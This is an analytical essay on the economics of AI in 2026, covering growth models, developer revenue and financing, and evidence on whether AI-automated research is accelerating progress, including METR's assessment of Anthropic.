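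AI has spread slowly partly because it has to be fitted to each workplace. Brookings separates the cost of training a general model from the "last mile" cost of customising it for each use. If customisation costs $200,000 and saves $10,000 a year per employee, a company with 100 employees recovers the money in about ten weeks, while one with two employees needs ten years. More capable models may need less customisation, but companies also have to reorganise work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and give the AI access to their records.

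Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that such human and organisational changes will set the pace of AI's effects, even if capabilities keep improving quickly. The flat McKinsey figure supports their argument. Fast revenue growth is consistent with it, because a company can buy a lot of AI before it learns to use it profitably.

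Adoption rates in surveys can also diverge from AI revenue because a company that occasionally uses a chatbot counts the same in a survey as one that runs a thousand coding agents. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens customers use rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Heavy users can therefore pay for a lot of AI development while most employers hardly use AI. Slow adoption would limit capability progress mainly if heavy users stopped increasing their spending before others caught up.

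### Acemoglu's low estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller effects. Potlogea and Ho give his estimate as an increase in US GDP of less than 2% over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks:

$$\text{gain} \approx (0.20 \times 0.23) \times (0.27 \times 0.54) \approx 0.7\%$$

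The first bracket assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that using it would pay off within ten years for 23% of those. The second assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs on each task and that labour makes up 54% of total costs. GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest in new equipment.

The weakness of Acemoglu's estimate is its inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early language models, most of which helped people work faster without replacing them. If AI could profitably do 30% of tasks and saved half their cost, the same multiplication would give 15%. The estimate is a reasonable account of what the AI of 2023 could do for the economy, but it assumes that most of the improvement investors are paying for won't happen.

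Even a small effect on GDP could support a large industry. A 2% increase in US output is worth about $600 billion a year. AI companies would earn only part of that, but someone who doubts explosive growth could still reasonably expect AI revenue to rise several-fold.

### GATE: a model in which expected returns set investment

Epoch AI has built a formal version of the incentive argument, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (2025). It links three calculations:

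1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together increase effective compute.
2. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for inference supplies more "digital workers" to do them.
3. Digital workers, people, capital and natural resources produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

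An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner anticipates the returns from automation, so investment rises long before AI produces much of value.

The returns depend on how badly the remaining human tasks hold back production. Economists describe this with a parameter ρ. In a simplified version of the model, if *x*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of work that goes into task *i*, with tasks numbered from 0 to 1, total effective labour is

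$$L = \left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ is below zero, more of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. GATE sets ρ to −0.65 by default. Suppose AI supplies unlimited free labour for a share *f* of the tasks. If displaced workers spread themselves over the remaining tasks, effective labour is multiplied by (1 − *f*) to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ. This multiplier becomes 1/(1 − *f*), which is Amdahl's law, if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. If displaced workers stop working instead, the exponent is 1/ρ.

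| Share of tasks automated | GATE's ρ, workers move | GATE's ρ, workers stop working | No substitution, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× | 2× |
| 90% | 345× | 35× | 10× |

Output rises by less than effective labour does, because workers also need equipment. In the US, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, so a 5.8-fold increase in labour with no extra capital would raise output about 2.9-fold.

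In the GATE model, world economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with about 3% in recent history. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to the model: investors who are unsure how far automation can go, developers who don't capture all the benefits of their research, and displaced workers who don't find other tasks. With these obstacles, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

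The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a very different result from similar reasoning about bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". In one version of their paper, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. The abstract of another version omits these numbers but still describes a "remarkably slow" acceleration. Weak links alone can't explain such small gains, since even the last column of the table shows effective labour doubling when AI does half of all tasks for free. The result must also depend on how fast machines take over tasks and how cheaply they do them, and Jones and Tonetti based their calibration on history. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will spread and improve faster than earlier machines did.

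GATE's predictions about investment are badly wrong so far. In the model, the best amount to invest in 2025 was $25 trillion, because if full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months is worth $25 trillion. But AI capital spending was still only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Adding uncertainty and benefits that investors don't capture reduced the model's initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the gap, and they consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

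Part of the explanation is probably that the planner values everyone's gains, whereas investors care only about their own profit. GATE also leaves out the robots needed for physical work and the time companies take to adopt new technology. In the announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model's best-supported insight is that expected returns can justify heavy spending before the revenue arrives, and AI companies and their lenders have behaved that way.

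### Revenue and compute spending in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
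| Increase over a year earlier | 12× | Almost 3× |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Compute spending | Nearly $10 billion in the quarter | About $50 billion planned for 2026 |

The OpenAI results come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Epoch AI reports OpenAI's compute budget, which is about three times that of 2025. Anthropic's compute spending, which was only $433 million in 2023, comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

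The two revenue figures aren't directly comparable, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

Revenue growth has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A few months of data are too little to show whether the slowdown is temporary. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

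Anthropic does not appear to sell everything at a loss. According to Epoch AI, in late 2025 it expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million. It made a loss in the third quarter, which it attributes mainly to compute that it bought at short notice, and also to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%.

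Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

### Who supplies the money

Shareholders have been willing to invest a great deal in AI. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November stock market listing, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The listing set a record despite investors' fears of an AI bubble, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

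Large technology companies pay for most of the data centres. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

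Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders finance chips on the basis of expected AI revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion in stages, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

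Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. This gap in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Other companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres, with Google covering some of the risk. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The unprotected debt supports that view, since some investors accepted Anthropic's risk without a guarantee.

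The same arrangement can spread losses. Broadcom profits when Anthropic uses more of its chips, so it has a reason to guarantee the loans. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose chip sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders at the same time. The Bank of England had such links in mind when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It warned that stress in one area could spread more easily. It also warned that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

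### What the money buys

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so a sum as large as Anthropic's share sale would pay for about two and a half such centres. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter.

Extra money doesn't always buy a proportional amount of compute. When chips, power or finished buildings are scarce, companies that bid against one another mostly raise the price. Anthropic says compute under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Similarly, doubling researchers' pay doesn't double the number of experienced researchers. Over several years, though, high prices and steady orders encourage suppliers to build more factories, and high pay encourages more people to train for the field.

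More compute reliably improves models, but with diminishing returns, so investors have to believe that each improvement is worth much more than the last. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can do half of it, because the employer no longer needs someone to finish it.

### Broad automation or automated research

AI developers disagree about which work would be most valuable to automate. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary jobs would create more value than automating research and development. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. They calculate that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Better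 equipment accounted for about half of that growth, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Companies that do research also keep only part of its benefits, because others copy the results.

Erdil and Barnett add that researchers' jobs are harder to automate than they look. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a standard list for medical scientists required nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. An AI that could do the whole job would also need to handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects. They argue that an AI with these abilities could replace most other workers too.

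Their comparison gives the total value of each kind of work, but a developer with a limited number of chips has to decide where the next AI worker is most useful. By their estimates, 1% more labour raises output about five times as much as 1% more research, but takes about 20 times as many workers. Each additional researcher would therefore add about four times as much to output as an additional ordinary worker. This calculation is rough because the research figure includes equipment and the benefits take years to appear. Good uses for extra workers could also run out much sooner in research. Still, the calculation suggests that the first AI workers might be most useful in research, even if most of the eventual value comes from other work.

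The benefits of research are hard to capture, which still favours Erdil and Barnett's view of where revenue will come from. The main exception is AI research, because a developer that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it in its own models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. OpenAI also uses AI in its research, and the value of its researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

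Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doubts that this loop could run very far on a fixed supply of chips. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance that it will within three years at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the same chance above 50%. For now, the two sources of value support each other, because customers pay for AI that does ordinary work, mostly on computers, and developers spend part of that income on automating their own research.

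### Rivalry between companies and states

Developers also invest because they fear falling behind. This motive differs from the prospect of capturing wages now paid to workers, since a company may spend heavily just to keep its position.

A standard economic model of contests shows how the two combine. Suppose *n* identical companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each then does best by spending

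$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

Two companies competing for the prize together spend half its value, and five spend 80%. More rivals mean more total spending and less profit, even if the prize stays the same. But if the prize halves, spending halves too. Commercial rivalry therefore strengthens the wage motive but can't replace it for long.

Anthropic's prospectus contains good evidence of rivalry. By Mowshowitz's account, the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't automate AI development, and it won't slow down alone, although it would accept industry-wide limits. A company that cared only about its share of the wage bill would have less reason to make its pace depend on what others do.

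Governments also want advanced AI for military strength, cyber security and independence from foreign suppliers, so a state could pay for AI that never made a profit. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet they keep training models close to the frontier. State funding motivated by rivalry could explain this, but investors may also be betting on future revenue, and some of the firms belong to large companies with other income. In the US, private investors and technology companies supply most of the money, so a loss of commercial confidence would matter even if the government still wanted to beat rival countries.

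### If revenue disappoints

Slower revenue growth could cause trouble even if revenue never fell. The table starts from combined annual revenue of $118 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate plus OpenAI's November rate) and combined compute spending of about $90 billion. Compute spending is assumed to keep growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
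|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $90 billion | $310 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Revenue if it triples each year | $118 billion | $354 billion | $1,062 billion |
| Revenue if it doubles each year | $118 billion | $236 billion | $472 billion |

If revenue triples each year, it roughly covers the cost of compute, though not salaries and other costs. If it only doubles, the companies need about $74 billion from investors in the first year and more than $600 billion in the second. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and has since sold shares, so the first year's gap looks manageable. Investors would be unlikely to cover the second year's unless they expected growth to recover.

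Doubling every year would still be exceptional for companies of this size. If revenue keeps tripling, You and Bye point out, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Growth has to slow at some point unless AI transforms the whole economy first. Even if models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep rising for a while as more companies learned to use them.

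After a shortfall, companies would still have the chips they had already installed. If customers bought fewer tokens, developers could move some of the idle chips to experiments and training, so research might speed up for a few months. Cheaper compute would also help smaller developers. But lenders would charge more, suppliers would be less willing to guarantee loans, and companies would cancel or delay new data centres. Because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, much of the effect of a funding cut in 2027 would reach the largest training runs only in 2028 or 2029.

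## AI systems that do AI research

A funding cut would slow the growth of compute, but AI could still improve quickly on the chips already installed if AI systems did enough of the research. Better AI adds research effort, which leads to better training methods, which produce better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion".

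*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automated research could slow down if discoveries get harder to make or if chips or data run short. In the paper, "self-sustaining acceleration" means progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of people or chips.

### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, *r*, measure how quickly discoveries get harder. Doubling cumulative research effort *E* multiplies software efficiency *A* by 2 to the power *r*, so in suitable units

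$$A = E^{\,r}$$

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, and running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort added each month is then proportional to *A*:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = kA = kE^{\,r}$$

The time needed to double *E* is therefore proportional to *E* to the power 1 − *r*. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 times for *r* = 1.2 and 1.15 times for *r* = 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

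| *r* | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If *r* stayed at 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. That is nearly eight years if the first doubling takes a year, and under eight months if it takes a month. No technology improves without limit, so *r* would have to fall eventually, but there could be a lot of progress before then.

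### Eth and Davidson's case

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that *r* is probably above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

They compared growth in software efficiency, measured in several areas of machine learning and computer science, with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that efficiency was probably growing faster. They also expect developers to be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make the first doubling short. If they are right, the first AI systems that could do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

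The answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at frontier developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of chips about threefold. The table applies that rate to several estimates.

| Software progress per year | Estimate | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
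| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues, all training | 1.14 |
| 10× | Anson Ho, all training | 2.10 |

These estimates of *r* fall both below and above 1, so they support Eth and Davidson's conclusion only if software progress is at the faster end of the range.

The simple formula also counts better software only as a way to run more AI researchers, but a more capable model can take over tasks that previously needed a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately, because extra copies help little while people still have to do an essential part of the work. It also allows for AI researchers duplicating one another's work, in which case a thousand times as many researchers would produce less than a thousand times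 the progress.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A thousand extra researchers would be much less useful if they all had to wait for the same chips. The outcome depends on how well labour can substitute for compute in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort *F* as a combination of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

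$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a developer gets 100 times as much labour but no extra compute. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of further labour would more than double it.

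Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give σ = 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

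But frontier models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute in frontier-sized experiments, which had become more expensive relative to wages, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

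The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include sales and office staff.

In the middle case, σ = 1, the threshold for *r* is 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. If labour and compute have equal shares, *r* has to exceed 2, and only the highest estimate in the table above does.

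Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If experiments have to grow with the frontier model, which also benefits from better algorithms, the chips can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson also suggest that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, which now take months. That would speed up each generation, but the same gain couldn't also be used to improve the model.

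### Scale-dependent gains

Some new algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so the past growth of training runs has raised measured software progress and therefore *r*. With a fixed stock of chips, this boost would disappear. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small.

Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of 3.3×. To find the gain with a fixed stock of chips, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5×.

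If research effort tripled over the year, the correction would lower *r* from 1.10 to 0.83, a modest change that still takes it below the threshold. Davidson expects the real error to be smaller because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between an invention and its measurement.

This is a reasonable defence of companies' internal figures, though Davidson is guessing how they calculate them. It is weaker for public estimates, some of which compare methods many years apart, and it doesn't cover inventions that researchers can find only by training larger models.

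### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two to three full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

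METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the 19 months before.

| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

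The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give a wider range of 1.1× to 2.9×, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The METR team was not unanimous about the overall judgment.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The figure is lower with other developers' models, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

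The unreleased models strengthen the case that progress sped up. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but internal models released to staff since then make that less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest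 factor.

AI still mostly helped people rather than working alone. METR found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to calculate *r*. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

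Anthropic's own figures are similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Their agreement adds little support, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

The finding matters for forecasts and for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has.

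### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must more than double in speed to double the overall pace. For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold to tenfold, software progress would have to be 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

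Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally (the σ = 1 case), research effort rises only with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October is a tenfold increase in labour.

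In informal Slack polls that month, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this increase that researchers were more than twice as productive as before, assuming each line of code is still as useful and concise. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

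### Research judgment

If chips limit research, AI can help most by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of real time. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems, at least two on each, and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

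The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an attempt by an expert. Frontier models' efficiency in using experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

A developer whose experiments are 2.3 times as efficient has, in effect, 2.3 times as many research chips. This efficiency gain is the most direct evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Newer models seem to reach good results much sooner without ending up much further ahead. The experiments were also tiny compared with frontier training, so they don't show whether AI can judge what will work at scale.

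Models seem weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The test covered only AI safety research, and even the experts often disagreed. Still, choosing a direction is a large part of research, and no quick experiment shows whether the choice was right.

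### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't prove that progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips, because Anthropic's compute and staff were growing the whole time. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times \frac{\text{rise in log research effort}}{\text{ECI point}} \times \frac{\text{ECI points}}{\text{rise in log software efficiency}} > 1$$

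They set *r* to 1 and the last term to 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data. Each extra ECI point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. By these estimates, the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though it has been getting stronger.

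Ramez Naam, who is more sceptical, uses their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that large gains on technical measures bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may even be necessary to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

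In September, before METR's assessment, Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. That assessment is good evidence of some acceleration on well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop. The frontier rose 24 ECI points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. If research labour rose tenfold over roughly that period, as Cotra's estimate suggests, it rose by about 10% per point. Total research effort rose by only about 5% per point if experiments matter as much as labour. Both figures are below the 15% threshold. If *r* is 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, which is between the two figures, so whether it is met depends on how much experiments matter.

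Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. AI seems to supply much more research labour for each gain in capability than Davidson had expected. The doubled pace is also evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps. But compute could cap progress at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

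The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company, so much of the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the forecast.

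By contrast, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. METR's assessment doesn't resolve his doubts about progress with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's supply was not fixed. But substantial help from AI seems to have already arrived, which makes a long wait for it look less likely.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of model training. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half of a developer's compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient saves only about half of the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. If code already runs a chip at 50% of its top speed, perfect code can only double that speed. And AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at ordinary jobs, for which useful data is scarcer.

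### Measurements that would settle the dispute

AI companies could answer most of these questions with records they already have and a few experiments. Davidson proposed the comparison of training methods described below, and Cunningham and colleagues made the other proposals.

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| This year's and last year's training methods, compared at last year's compute | Software progress without help from larger runs |
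| Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI used for research, adjusted for prices | Growth in research effort, which is the other half of *r* |
| Progress of teams that receive different amounts of labour and compute at random | How far labour can replace experiments |
| Productivity of researchers who receive more or less capable models at random | How much research effort each gain in capability adds |
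| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How close research is to full automation |

Spending on AI for research is the least known of these. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting figure, outsiders can't tell whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The experiment on labour and compute would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could use AI agents for the extra labour. If teams with many more agents but no extra chips kept speeding up for several months, the compute objection would be much weaker. If they sped up once and then levelled off, Erdil's and Naam's doubts would look much stronger. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,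 or both.
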